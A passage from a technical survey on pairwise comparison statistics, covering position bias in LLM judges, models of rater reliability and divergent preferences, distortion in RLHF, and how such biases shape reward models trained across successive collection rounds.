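| | The same four | 1,802 from MT-Bench | 17–38% |

A high rate of changed verdicts after swapping the answers does not in itself prove that a judge favours one place, because a judge choosing at random would change its verdict 50% of the time. Shaik and colleagues checked for this by repeating 100 pairs in the same order. None of the verdicts changed, while swapping the answers changed between 19 and 47 of them. However, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two models sometimes changed their verdicts on identical prompts, even with the randomness setting at zero.

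The direction of the bias can depend on the task. Xu and colleagues estimated a position effect close to zero (0.05 logits) for Claude Haiku 4.5 on short factual answers. But on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found a coefficient of −2.35 for the same model, a strong preference for the second text. Of the 908 pairs on which the model's verdict depended on order, it chose the second text both times in 794 and the first text both times in one.

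GPT-4o-mini favoured the second answer in both of those studies, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it chose the first answer in most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini looked more balanced, doing so on 17, but both judges showed a significant position effect on 24 individual questions. A judge's average position effect can therefore be near zero even when individual questions show strong effects in opposite directions.

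Newer and larger models are generally less affected by the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from 50% for each of 21 judges. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen3 8B, and was smaller for frontier and reasoning models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the answers in 439 pairs, counted how often the verdict changed, and subtracted the changes that occurred when they repeated the prompt unaltered. The swap hardly changed the verdicts of five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it did change those of all eight typed decision models. These models return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and most are language models fine-tuned for this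 purpose.

Position still affects models' choices on harder judgments. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a machine-learning research design and a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the clearest position effects. In 92% of the cases it got right in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the flaw, so the order affected its choice even on flaws it could evidently recognise.

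Xu and colleagues estimated a position effect of 1.36 logits for Claude Opus 4.8, enough for the first of two equally good answers to win 80% of the time. This estimate comes from a single set of 30 answers. The ordinary Bradley-Terry fit still identified all five of the best answers because the data covered both orders of every pair. So a strong position effect does not necessarily distort a ranking when the order is balanced.

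### Why close pairs are the most exposed

With a position effect of 0.5 logits, moving an item from second to first changes its chance of winning by the following amounts.

| True gap (logits) | Chance when second | Chance when first | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| 1 | 62% | 82% | 20 |
| 2 | 82% | 92% | 11 |
| 4 | 97% | 99% | 2 |

If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, and the position effect is stronger than the judge's preference between the two answers, position decides the outcome every time.

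The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) reports that position matters less when the quality gap between the items is larger. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) found the same for pairs of scientific papers with different review scores, although the relationship was weak. Lukassen and colleagues similarly found that most of their tests, which covered position and eight other biases, mainly changed verdicts that the typed decision models were unsure of.

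Position bias does less damage under random pairing because many pairs are far apart. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a similar finding that judges disagreed mostly on close pairs, which limited the effect on rankings. An adaptive scheduler removes much of this protection by selecting close pairs. If it also repeats a close pair in the same order, a consistent but biased judge will return the same verdict each time, and the fit will count each repeat as new evidence.

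A strong position effect also makes close pairs less informative. When $b$ is 2, a comparison between equal items provides only 42% of the information it would provide with no position effect, even if the fitted model includes the correct position term. Reaching the same precision would take about 2.4 times as many judgments.

### What the corrections cost

If the goal is a ranking, judging each prompt once with the answers in random order is usually a better use of judgments than judging it in both orders. Suppose two language models are evenly matched over many prompts, and the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt in the same order. If a share $f$ of its verdicts change when the answers are swapped, judging 100 prompts in both orders is as precise as judging $100/(1-f)$ different prompts once each in random order. When $f$ is 20%, the 200 judgments from swapping are only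 as precise as 125 in random order. Swapping matches the precision of the same number of judgments in random order only when $f$ reaches 50%.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the order of options in a scoring rubric. Random shuffling is enough if the only aim is a better correlation with human ratings.

Swapping is more useful when individual verdicts matter. On JudgeBench, which has reference answers, the judges tested by Shaik and colleagues were right on 60–69% of the pairs whose verdict stayed the same after a swap. On the other pairs, their original verdict was right 47–51% of the time, no better than chance, so calling those pairs ties loses little information.

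A position term can account for order without a full swap, in which every pair is judged in both orders. Cai and colleagues kept all the verdicts of five order-sensitive language-model judges in one order but only 5% in the other, leaving 105 judgments per 100 pairs instead of 200. A pooled fit that ignored order became much worse at predicting human votes, while fits with a position term for each judge stayed stable on all three datasets. They also stayed stable when the researchers added eight simulated judges that chose the first answer 90% of the time.

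The position term also helped in simulations that broke its main assumption, that the position effect is the same for every pair. When the effect varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 1 logit, the rank correlation with the true order (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.97 to 0.93, which was still higher than the 0.89 from using only the human votes.

It may also be possible to swap only the pairs whose verdicts are likely to change. Shaik and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a judge's internal activations just before its first verdict, to predict whether a swap would change that verdict. Given one pair whose verdict would change and one whose verdict wouldn't, the classifier assigned the first a higher risk 85% of the time for the judge on which it worked best, and 62% for the worst of the four. This method needs access to the model's internals, and the researchers didn't measure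 how many judgments it would save. With a typed decision model, an analyst could swap only the pairs with probabilities near 50%. But Lukassen and colleagues found these models 37 times cheaper than the 2026 language models, so judging every pair in both orders would cost about an eighteenth as much as getting one verdict per pair from a language model.

Swapping or randomising the order of a pair does not remove other biases. When Xu and colleagues combined verdicts from both orders by majority vote, the share of best answers they found stayed at 61%, because the judges still favoured more elaborate answers.

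## What happens when raters differ?

Comparing items in pairs removes differences in how severe raters are, but not differences in how carefully they judge, which kinds of item they favour or what they like. If raters are given pairs at random, carelessness mostly moves the scores closer together. Differences in taste can do more harm because they can cause an item to rank first even though another would serve people better on average. If each person votes only once, it may be impossible to detect this from the votes.

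### What a comparison cancels

A harsh marker and a lenient one can still choose the same essay from a pair. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, model this for subjective labels, such as whether an online comment is toxic. Each rater gives personal weights to a comment's features and adds them up. The rater answers yes or no by comparing the total with a personal threshold, but chooses the more toxic of two comments by comparing their totals, so the threshold doesn't matter. In their simulations, comparisons gave more accurate labels than majority votes under most conditions.

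The personal weights matter, so a bias that raters share, such as a reaction to the race of the person in a profile picture, still affects the scores.

### Careful and careless raters

A well-known model of reliability is CrowdBT, which comes from Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise ranking aggregation in a crowdsourced setting*. It gives each rater $k$ a reliability $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1:

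$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \eta_k\,\sigma(\lambda_i - \lambda_j) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(\lambda_j - \lambda_i)$$

A rater with $\eta_k = 1$ follows the Bradley-Terry model, and one with $\eta_k = 0.5$ chooses at random. A rater with $\eta_k$ near 0 usually picks the worse item, perhaps because they misread the instructions.

An ordinary fit treats all these raters alike. The table shows the result when half of the votes on every pair come from careful raters and half are random.

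| True gap (logits) | Better item's win rate, careful raters | Win rate, all votes | Fitted gap (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 88% | 69% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 98% | 74% | 1.05 |

The order is still right, but large gaps shrink more than small ones. No item can win more than 75% of these votes, however good it is. The pooled votes also don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, even though every careful rater follows it. If A is one logit above B and B is one logit above C, the fitted gaps between A and B and between B and C add up to 0.94 logits, but comparing A with C directly gives a gap of 0.80.

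CrowdBT corrects for this by estimating each rater's reliability along with the scores and giving careless raters less influence. When two items have equal scores, a rater with a reliability of 0.75 supplies a quarter as much information as a perfectly reliable one. Bugakova and colleagues point out that workers with a position bias get a reliability near 0.5, so their answers have almost no effect on the scores.

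Other models multiply the score gap by a sensitivity $\gamma_k$ for each rater, so the log-odds are $\gamma_k(\lambda_i - \lambda_j)$. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares CrowdBT with several models of this kind, and *Who can we trust?* (2026) applies the idea to language-model judges, with a separate value for each judge or for each judge on each aspect of quality. At a gap of 4 logits, a CrowdBT rater with $\eta_k = 0.9$ and a rater with sensitivity $\gamma_k = 0.5$ both choose the better item a little under 90% of the time. At a gap of 8 logits, the first chooses it 90% of the time and the second 98%. CrowdBT therefore suits people who sometimes click without looking, and a sensitivity parameter suits people who find fine distinctions hard.

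Adaptive pair selection makes careless raters harder to detect because it tends to choose closely matched items. When two items are evenly matched, every rater is right half the time, so the result gives no information about the rater's reliability. Suppose a rater's reliability is 0.9, the item scores are known, and the rater judges 50 pairs. If the better item in each pair is the favourite by 2 to 1, the estimated reliability has a standard error of about 0.20, which is too large to rule out random clicking. If the gap in each pair is 4 logits, the standard error is about 0.05. Including a few very easy pairs therefore helps estimate rater reliability, though it adds little information about the items.

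### When careful raters see different items

The ranking of the items is reliable only if each pair gets a similar mix of raters. Many platforms have good reasons to vary the mix. They may send contested items to their most trusted raters, or new items to whoever is online.

Suppose A and B are both 2 logits better than a reference item. Careful raters compare A with the reference, while the half-random crowd from the table compares B with it. The fitted scores are 2 for A and 0.80 for B, so A appears to be 1.2 logits better than B even though they are equally good. Even if B were 3 logits better than the reference, its fitted score would be only 0.98, so it would still rank below A, and collecting more votes wouldn't correct this.

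Adding a reliability for each rater solves this only if the crowd also judges some pairs that the careful raters have judged. If the crowd only compares B with the reference, a 69% win rate could mean careless raters and a large gap, or careful raters and a small gap. Assigning raters to pairs at random creates overlap between the two groups without extra planning.

### Raters who favour one group of items

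Some raters are careful but favour a kind of item, such as candidates of their own sex or essays from their own school. The usual way to model this is to add a term like the one for position. Let $g_i$ be 1 if item $i$ belongs to the group in question and 0 otherwise, and let $b_k$ be evaluator $k$'s favouritism towards that group:

$$\log\frac{P_k(i \text{ beats } j)}{P_k(j \text{ beats } i)} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j + b_k\,(g_i - g_j)$$

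The bias term cancels when both items belong to the same group, so estimated gaps within a group remain correct. When the items come from different groups, opposite biases shrink the estimated gap even if the biases average to zero, as a balanced position effect does. If half of the evaluators favour the group by one logit and the other half favour the rest by one logit, a true gap of 1 logit is estimated as 0.80.

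Simulations with 100 items and 50 evaluators suggest that this model works well under its own assumptions. Its ranking stayed accurate as favouritism grew, while the ordinary fit, CrowdBT and factorBT became less accurate. CrowdBT and factorBT misclassified some strongly biased evaluators as deliberately giving wrong answers.

Researchers have also fitted the model to a public dataset in which 4,091 crowd workers judged which of two people in photographs looked older. By the model's estimates, some workers tended to see men as older and others tended to see women as older. Workers' errors matched these estimates when a pair showed a man and a woman, but did not depend on them when both people were the same sex. This is the expected pattern if the model measures favouritism rather than carelessness.

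Comparisons can show how evaluators differ, but not how biased they are on average. If every score in the group rises by 0.5 and every $b_k$ falls by 0.5, all the predicted probabilities stay the same. In the simulations, both groups had the same distribution of true quality, so there was no real difference to mistake for bias, but nobody can be sure that this is true of real candidates.

Xu and colleagues prove the same thing for language-model judges that prefer elaborate answers. In 48 sets of real verdicts, the data fit equally well however this preference was divided between the judge's liking for elaboration and elaborate answers being better, and 26 times as many comparisons did not change this. A correction still gives an estimate, but only because it assumes that elaboration and quality are unrelated. In their tests, the correction became harmful once the correlation between the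 two exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

They suggest two ways to get the missing information. An analyst can check the correction against a few items of known quality, or present the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so that any difference in wins must come from the elaboration. With essays, an analyst could similarly show the same essay to some raters under a boy's name and to others under a girl's name.

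### Raters who want different things

Raters can also be careful and fair but have different tastes. Suppose the population consists of several types of rater, each of which follows its own Bradley-Terry model. If type $h$ makes up a share $\omega_h$ of the raters, Fang and colleagues give the pooled probability as

$$p_{ij} = \sum_h \omega_h\,\sigma\big(\lambda^{(h)}_i - \lambda^{(h)}_j\big)$$

This average is generally not a Bradley-Terry model, and it can contain a cycle even when each group of raters has a consistent order. Suppose three equally large groups rank three items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with neighbouring items 2 logits apart. In the pooled votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 59% of the time.

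Pooling can mislead even with two items. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A by 0.5 logits and 20% prefer B by 3.

| Raters | Share | Preference for A (logits) | Votes for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| Minority | 20% | −3.0 | 4.7% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.2 on average | 50.7% |

A wins the vote, although B is ahead by 0.2 logits on average. The minority's strong preference has little effect on the vote because the logistic curve flattens. Going from indifference to a 3-logit preference raises a rater's chance of choosing B from 50% to 95%, and an even stronger preference could add at most 5 points. With a million votes, A's lead would be about 15 standard errors from zero.

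Comparing averages relies on the questionable assumption that a logit represents the same amount of benefit for everyone. A person who picks B 95% of the time may care about it a great deal, or may prefer it only slightly but judge very carefully. Votes alone don't separate strength of preference from consistency, so the claim that B is "really" better needs other evidence.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

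Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the data, such as the rater's identity, the instructions the rater received, or the date. They prove that, with an even schedule and unlimited data, a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled votes ranks items by the Borda score described earlier, which they call the Borda count. Here the score averages over raters as well as opponents.

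They also show that an item's Borda count is the average of its percentile in each rater's own ranking. The fit therefore measures how much a rater prefers A to B by how many other items fall between them. Suppose there are ten items, and raters always choose the one they rank higher. For 80% of raters, A is first and B second. For the other 20%, B is first and A last. Raters have no shared opinion about the other eight items. A beats a random rival 80% of the time and B does so 91% of the time, so B has the highest Borda count even though 80% of raters prefer A.

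That may be a sensible compromise, but raters can manipulate it. If the majority pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 20% and A would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way whenever a company trains on pooled votes.

The result also depends on even sampling. In the same example, a scheduler that concentrated on the two leaders would mostly compare A with B. A wins 80% of those comparisons, so with enough of them the fit would rank A first.

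Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled learning ranks items by average benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every item. It can fail when one item divides people much more than another. Their example is a college-advice chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students, so training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less. Most users benefit slightly from this, but those who need the money lose much more. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

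### How much benefit can pooling lose?

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, measures this loss as distortion. It is the average benefit of the best possible choice divided by the average benefit of the choice a method makes, in the worst case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for people who each follow their own Bradley-Terry model. Every item gives each person a benefit between 0 and 1, and the log-odds of a vote are $\beta$ times the difference in benefit. If each person votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

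$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

If people choose their least favourite item over their favourite 1% of the time, $\beta$ is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

A numerical version of their proof shows where the loss comes from. Suppose 2.3% of people get a benefit of 1 from one special item and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from the special item and 0.01 from each of the others. Every pair then splits 50:50, so the votes can't be used to identify the special item, even though its average benefit is 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others.

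Some methods do much worse than the bound. The table gives the guarantees Gölz and colleagues prove. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a chatbot to score well on a reward model while staying close to its original behaviour. Nash learning aims for a mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other mix.

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
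| Any method, one vote per person | At least 2.34 when $\beta = 4.6$ |
| Nash learning | 2.34 when $\beta = 4.6$ |
| Borda count | At most 5.5 when $\beta = 4.6$ |
| RLHF that must stay close to the original chatbot | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| RLHF when some pairs of items meet unusually often | No limit |

RLHF can do so badly because the fit depends most on the most common comparisons. If most of these involve a response that the chatbot can hardly ever give under its training limits, the fit may be wrong about the two responses the chatbot has to choose between.

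Gölz and colleagues argue that this should worry the operators of Chatbot Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often. The site's reweighting aims to count every pair equally, which should bring it closer to the Borda case as long as every pair has some votes. The researchers also constructed these as worst cases, and nobody has measured how much benefit real leaderboards or chatbots lose this way.

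Social choice theorists also judge methods by axioms, which are properties that a fair method should have, such as the resistance to near-copies discussed earlier. Another axiom is that a method should not favour an item that loses to every other item by majority vote. This can rule out the item with the highest average benefit, as would happen to the special item in the example above if the minority were slightly smaller. Gölz and colleagues prove that any method that satisfies a version of this axiom is subject to the same bound of 2.34, even if each person votes many times.

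Voting theory doesn't apply directly to preference data. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) notes that ballots usually cover most of the candidates and report preferences without noise, while preference data is noisy and doesn't cover most of the candidates. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) assumes that each person's benefit from an item is a weighted sum of the item's features. This makes its distortion measure robust to duplicate items, but the assumption fails if the features leave out something people care about.

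### Remedies and the data they need

The remedy with the fewest data requirements is to estimate a range of values for each item. Siththaranjan and colleagues train reward models that give each response either a mean and a variance or a probability for each of several possible values. The variance represents disagreement and should not vanish with more data. They tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text explained a 0.89 share of the variation for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure indicated that information was missing, even though the model had no labels for the two tasks.

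They also used these ranges to score answers more cautiously. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on the combined data gave the harmful answer the higher score 25% of the time. Scoring answers by the low end of their range reduced this rate to 20% with one version of the method and 13% with the other, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. Scoring them by the average of the range raised the rate to 31% and 32%.

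This method works without information about who voted, but it can't identify which raters disagree with each other. It also assumes that the values of the two responses vary independently, even though the same rater judges both. A 50:50 vote on a single pair is as consistent with every rater being indifferent as with raters being split into two opposed camps, so the estimated variance depends on patterns across many pairs.

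Another approach is to fit a separate model for each group of raters. Gölz and colleagues describe methods that sort raters into clusters and then, for example, maximise the reward of the worst-off cluster. This approach assumes a few groups with stable tastes. It also requires either a recorded characteristic that separates the groups, such as income, or several votes that can be traced to each rater.

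Single unlabelled votes are not enough to tell whether raters differ. In the example with two items, a 50.7% vote for A could come from a population split 80:20 in its tastes or from one in which everyone prefers A by 0.03 logits. Asking each person twice would distinguish the two cases. If the answers were independent given the person's taste, people would repeat their choice 61% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the uniform one. A few hundred people would be enough to see the difference, but people remember their answers, so in practice it would be better to ask about related pairs.

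An analyst can learn that groups exist more easily than who belongs to them. Even if the analyst knew both groups' preferences exactly, one vote for B would raise the chance that a person belongs to the minority from 20% to only 39%. Three independent votes for the minority's side, on pairs that divide the groups as sharply as this one, would raise it to 80%. The analyst needs even more data to learn the preferences at the same time, and Fang and colleagues describe such mixtures as notoriously difficult to analyse.

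Personalisation goes further by estimating each rater's own scores. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a judge's scores into a shared ranking, the judge's sensitivity to that ranking, and a few patterns of disagreement. In the paper's example, a programming expert prefers a terse but correct answer to a polished one with a fatal bug, while two general-purpose judges prefer the polished one. The correct answer wins only 31% of the pooled votes, and collecting more votes only makes that result look more certain.

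A reliability model could make this worse because it tends to count disagreement with the majority as carelessness, and so may give the expert less weight. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) treats reliability and preference as separate sources of variation, but an analyst who fits only one can easily confuse the two.

The main version of Yu and colleagues' method requires each judge's comparisons to link all the items. With 20 items, that means at least 19 different pairs per judge, and many more for precise estimates. This is feasible for a panel of language models but not for website visitors who vote once. Personalisation for ordinary users therefore requires assuming that people differ in only a few ways, so that a handful of votes is enough to estimate a new user's preferences.

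With any of these methods, someone still has to decide whose preferences should prevail. If a company has to choose one answer for everyone in the 80:20 example, majority rule selects A, while the average and a rule that minimises the largest loss to either group both select B.

### When the raters change during collection

Like a change in tasks, a change in the mix of raters can put early and late items on different scales. Suppose the 80:20 population compares A with B and gives A 50.7% of the votes. The minority then grows to half of the raters, and an exact copy of A is added and compared only with B. The copy wins 33% of the votes, so the fit places it 0.72 logits, or about 124 Elo points, below the original. All the raters voted honestly, but the results depend on when they voted, which the fit does not take into account.

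A change in rater reliability has a similar effect. If careful raters judged the early items and half of the later votes are random, a new item that is 2 logits better than an old one will appear only 0.80 logits better. Adaptive selection makes this worse when it gives new items most of the votes, because the old items' scores then still mostly reflect the earlier raters' votes.

The simplest check is to have the new raters judge some of the old pairs. In this example, A's share against B would drop from 51% to 33%. With 200 votes in each period, the difference would be about 3.5 standard errors.

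It also helps to keep some of the original raters. If they vote as before but the newcomers vote differently, the pool of raters has changed. If the original raters' votes have changed too, the cause is more likely to be new instructions, different tasks or a general shift in taste.

The original raters should judge the new items as well. Otherwise, a liking for new items among the later raters can't be distinguished from higher quality, for the same reason that average favouritism can't. This overlap shows how the two groups of raters differ, and an analyst who knows which group each rater belongs to can then reweight the votes to a fixed mix of the groups. But someone still has to choose that mix, and original raters who leave before the new items arrive can't provide the overlap later.

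## How do these distortions pass into reward models?

A small error in a reward model's training comparisons can become a preference that affects how the model scores responses nobody has judged. Random errors mostly average out, but if an error keeps coinciding with a feature such as length, the model learns to reward that feature. A chatbot trained on those rewards then shifts towards the responses that the model overrates. Researchers have measured both the style preferences of reward models and the damage from optimising against them, but the evidence that position effects, late entry or changing raters cause these problems is mostly indirect.

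### Scores for features instead of items

Most responses in preference data appear in only one comparison, against another response to the same prompt. No chain of comparisons links responses to different prompts, so only the reward model's shared weights put them on a common scale.

Fang and colleagues describe a reward model as a Bradley-Terry model in which every item's own score is zero and only its features count. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the log-odds that response $y$ beats response $y'$ are

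$$\sum_f w_f\,\big(x_f(y) - x_f(y')\big)$$

where $x_f$ is the amount of feature $f$ in a response and $w_f$ is the reward per unit. Real networks learn their own features and combine them in more complicated ways, but the sum shows what a comparison can teach. Anything the two responses share cancels out. A feature that tends to differ in the winner's favour gets a positive weight, whether or not it caused the win.

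Errors unrelated to any feature do much less harm. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators judged each pair of responses. The researchers trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on one randomly chosen verdict per pair. The first model correctly predicted 70.9% of unanimous verdicts and the second 71.0%, compared with 66.8% before training.

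A reward model can also choose the right response for the wrong reason. Some reward models write a critique of both responses before choosing one. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that 20–30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even from strong models. Because there are only two options, a model can choose correctly by luck, and training on the choice alone rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound judgment.

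### How a position effect becomes a preference for length

Suppose annotators compare two equally good responses and favor the one on the left by 0.5 logits. The software always puts the newer chatbot's response on the left, and this response is 100 tokens longer than its rival (a token is a word or part of a word). The longer response then wins 62% of the time. If length is the only feature that the reward model can use, it matches this rate by giving each token 0.5/100 = 0.005 logits of reward.

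The table shows what happens if the longer response is on the left less often.

| Longer response on the left | Longer response wins | Learned reward per token | Bonus for 500 extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs | 62% | 0.005 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 57% | 0.003 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 52% | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The exact figure also depends on how much the length gap varies. If half the gaps are 50 tokens and half are 150, the first row's reward per token falls from 0.005 to about 0.004.

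On a leaderboard, this position effect could raise the newer chatbot's score by about 0.5 logits. In the reward model, 500 extra tokens add 2.5 logits to a response's score, which implies a 92% win rate against an equally good response. No annotator compared responses that differed so much in length. A real network might learn a curve that flattens out, but these comparisons don't determine where it should flatten. Randomising the display order for later data would not remove what the model had learned from the earlier data.

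Real preference data often has an imbalance of this size. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that annotators across open datasets chose the longer response 56–63% of the time, equivalent to an advantage of 0.24 to 0.53 logits. Longer responses may often be better, so this imbalance may not all be error, and the figures don't show how much of it, if any, comes from position.

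### Removing a style preference by reweighting pairs

Wang and colleagues measured style preferences with RM-Bench, a test that presents correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. They trained a reward model on about 75,000 public preference pairs. It scored the correct response higher 87.6% of the time when that response had the richer style (the Easy part of the test), but only 42.4% of the time, which is below chance, when the incorrect response had the richer style (the Hard part).

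They then looked for training pairs that contributed to this preference. The method starts from the trained network and samples many slightly altered versions of its weights. If the versions that fit a particular training pair better also tend to do worse on the Hard part, giving that pair more weight should make Hard performance worse. The researchers call this response a susceptibility. For training pair $z$ and a test loss $\phi$, it is

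$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi,\; \ell_z - L\big]$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on that pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance is taken over the sampled networks. The researchers specify how they want each test loss to change, calculate the smallest change in the weights of the training pairs that should produce this, and train the model again. If a pair's calculated weight is negative, they swap its winner and loser.

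A simple target used only the three parts of the test, and a finer one also separated chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety question. About 5% of pairs had negative weights with the simple target, and 18% with the finer one.

| Accuracy | Original weights | Simple target | Finer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
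| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the simple target, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 percentage points but accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. The new model relied much less on style but was not more accurate overall. The drop on Easy was partly intended, because style had pointed to the correct answer there. The finer target improved overall accuracy on RM-Bench but lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test, by 4.3 points.

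The weights did more than penalise length, since their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23. Reweighting by length alone overcorrected the model, which then did better on Hard than on Easy, and its RewardBench 2 score fell by much more than with the original weights.

The simple target had one serious side effect, a 44-point drop in accuracy on the Easy part for harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, apparently in part because the preferred answer was so much longer. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13 points and left the improvement on Hard intact.

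Inverse-probability weighting requires knowing how the scheduler chose each pair. This method instead requires a test that exposes the fault, and a model can then improve on that test without improving elsewhere. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 and 13.6 points on a smaller and a larger model from the same family, but by only 2.8 points on a model from another family. All these results are for reward models, not for chatbots trained with them.

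### Collecting comparisons in rounds

Developers often collect preference data in rounds while the chatbot is improving. Anthropic described weekly updates of this kind in 2022, and Meta collected weekly batches for Llama 2 in 2023. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the basic procedure, in which "policy" means the chatbot in its current state:

1. Sample a prompt and two responses from the current policy, ask which is better, and add the result to the data.
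2. Fit the reward model to all the data collected up to that point.
3. Train the policy on the new rewards, then return to the first step.

Meta has recently followed this pattern, with some additions. The CharacterFlywheel team developed 15 versions of its chatbot from January 2024 to April 2025. After each public release, the team sampled conversations from the latest traffic, and annotators judged alternative responses to them. Some responses came from a pool of models and others from prompting a model to rewrite a response. The team removed pairs whose responses differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to rely on these features.

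Others now update the reward signal during training. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba keep retraining the model that scores critiques, because the critiques change as training proceeds. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a wider move from fixed reward models to ones that change with the policy.

Meta's results show how quickly a reward model can go out of date. The table gives the accuracy of four successive reward models on four batches of comparisons from late 2024.

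| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each model did well on batches in its training data and much worse on later ones. In a second set, where annotators chatted with the bot themselves, accuracy on later batches was only 50–55%, close to guessing. Adding a new batch to the training data removed this drop for that batch without reducing accuracy on old ones. Meta kept its annotation guidelines largely the same, so a change in instructions is probably not the main cause of the drop. But we can't separate the effects of new responses, new prompts and new annotators using this table.

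### When responses, raters and pairs change together

These changes affect a reward model differently from a leaderboard. If both responses in a pair come from the same round, anything that all new responses share cancels out, so the comparison can't make the model overrate new responses in general. It can still change the reward for features that differ within the pair.

For example, suppose early annotators favour responses with emojis by 0.4 logits, while later annotators dislike emojis by the same amount. If 80% of the pairs that differ in emojis come from the early rounds, a reward model fitted to the pooled data gives emojis a reward of about 0.24 logits, even though the later annotators dislike them. Pooling annotators with different tastes in a single round has the same effect.

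The policy can also stop producing the comparisons that would correct an early error. Suppose annotators don't care about emojis, but the response with emojis happens to win more often in the first 100 pairs where only one response has them. With that many pairs, chance alone gives the estimated reward for emojis a standard error of 0.2 logits. If training then pushes the policy to use emojis in 98% of its responses, only about 4% of new pairs will differ in emojis, compared with 50% when half of all responses have them. The policy rarely tries plain responses again, much as a bandit algorithm abandons an arm after a bad start. Including some responses from other models, as Meta does, should reduce this problem.

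A reward model may still fit the policy's later responses poorly, however many comparisons of the original policy's responses it is trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains this with the result, described earlier, that a misspecified model fits best where comparisons are most common.

Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old comparisons, but with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce:

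$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y^+)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^+)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y^-)}$$

If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write the winning response and twice as likely to write the losing one, the pair counts six times as much. The method needs no new judgments. In summarisation tests with a small language model, it raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a separate reward model.

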